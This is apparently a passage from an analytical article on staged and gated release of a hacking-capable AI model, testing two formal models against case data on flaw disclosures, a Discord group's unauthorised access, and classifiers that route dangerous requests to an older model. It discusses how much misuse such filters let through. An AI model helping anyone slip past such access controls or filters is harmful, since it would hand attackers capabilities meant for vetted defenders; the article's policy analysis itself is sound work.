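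The partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The partners, which are among the largest companies in the industry, therefore did not develop the backlog that slowed open-source maintainers. Mosk could not observe when users installed the patches.

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so most of the fall came from a rise in disclosures. If disclosures double while the number exploited stays the same, the share halves. The fall is therefore not strong evidence that the head start prevented attacks.

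The result shows that publishing many more flaws gave attackers no visible advantage. The benefit of the head start may also take longer to appear in the data, since a flaw repaired in May might otherwise have stayed hidden for years before someone exploited it. For now, the data neither confirm nor refute Landolt and colleagues' prediction of a fifth fewer attacks.

Mosk also found that the programme benefited some defenders outside it who did not get Mythos Preview, an effect that neither formal model includes. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software, and who had no access to Mythos Preview themselves, reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Mythos Preview seems to have taken over much of the search at the largest companies, pushing human experts towards software that had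 received less attention.

### Where the cases contradict the assumptions

Both papers assume that the chosen defenders keep the model to themselves, but a group on Discord began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Commey adds the rates for different routes, so a developer could account for leaks by raising λ. The increase should grow with the number of partners, so admitting more defenders spreads the protection but shortens the expected lead.

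Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, but GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at several hacking tasks and clearly worse at building exploits. One value of λ cannot describe both skills, so a developer using the formula would have to calculate the window separately for each skill it wants to keep scarce.

Another assumption is that the developer sets a schedule and keeps to it. Anthropic could not guarantee a schedule, because the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release and later chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again.

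Landolt and colleagues assume that access is all or nothing, and this is the assumption that matters most for comparing delay with gating. Their attacker has only the old model until the public release, then gets everything the new one can do. Anthropic instead sold Fable 5 to everyone, used classifiers to pass dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, and let vetted users do more. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards to future work, but their result suggests why this arrangement could work well. If the classifiers work, attackers get hacking help only from an older model while vetted defenders use the new one. Defenders then keep their advantage after the public release, and ordinary customers don't have to wait.

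### How a gated public release would score

Commey's category of controlled access covers both lending a model to 50 organisations and selling it to the public behind filters, which are very different policies. The baseline numbers fit the lending policy better. In the baseline, controlled access has a benefit of only 0.08 a year, compared with 0.34 for safeguarded open weights, and reaches fewer than a fifth as many defenders as an open release.

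A gated public release provides much more of the benefit, since programmers, businesses and most scientists can use the model. In Commey's equations, a constant benefit adds its yearly value divided by the discount rate to the welfare score. Controlled access scores −1.459 and needs another 0.392 to match the best defender-first window. At the discount rate of 0.35, that requires 0.137 more benefit a year. Raising the yearly benefit of controlled access from 0.08 to about 0.22 would therefore make it the best of the four policies at the baseline. This increase is a little over half of the extra benefit that Commey gives to safeguarded open weights.

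This calculation uses Commey's assumption that controlled access allows 4% of the opportunistic misuse that open weights with minimal safeguards would allow. A service open to the public would probably allow more. If its filters let through 20%, a gated release would need a benefit of about 0.32 to come out ahead, almost as much as the 0.34 that safeguarded open weights provide. Even with a benefit of 0.34, it would lose its advantage if the filters let through more than about 24%.

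All these figures are based on Commey's illustrative inputs, so they can't prove that gating is better. But they show that the baseline ranking of delay above control depends on assuming that control serves very few people. For a model sold to millions, the comparison depends on how much misuse gets past the filters, which nobody outside the developer can currently measure.
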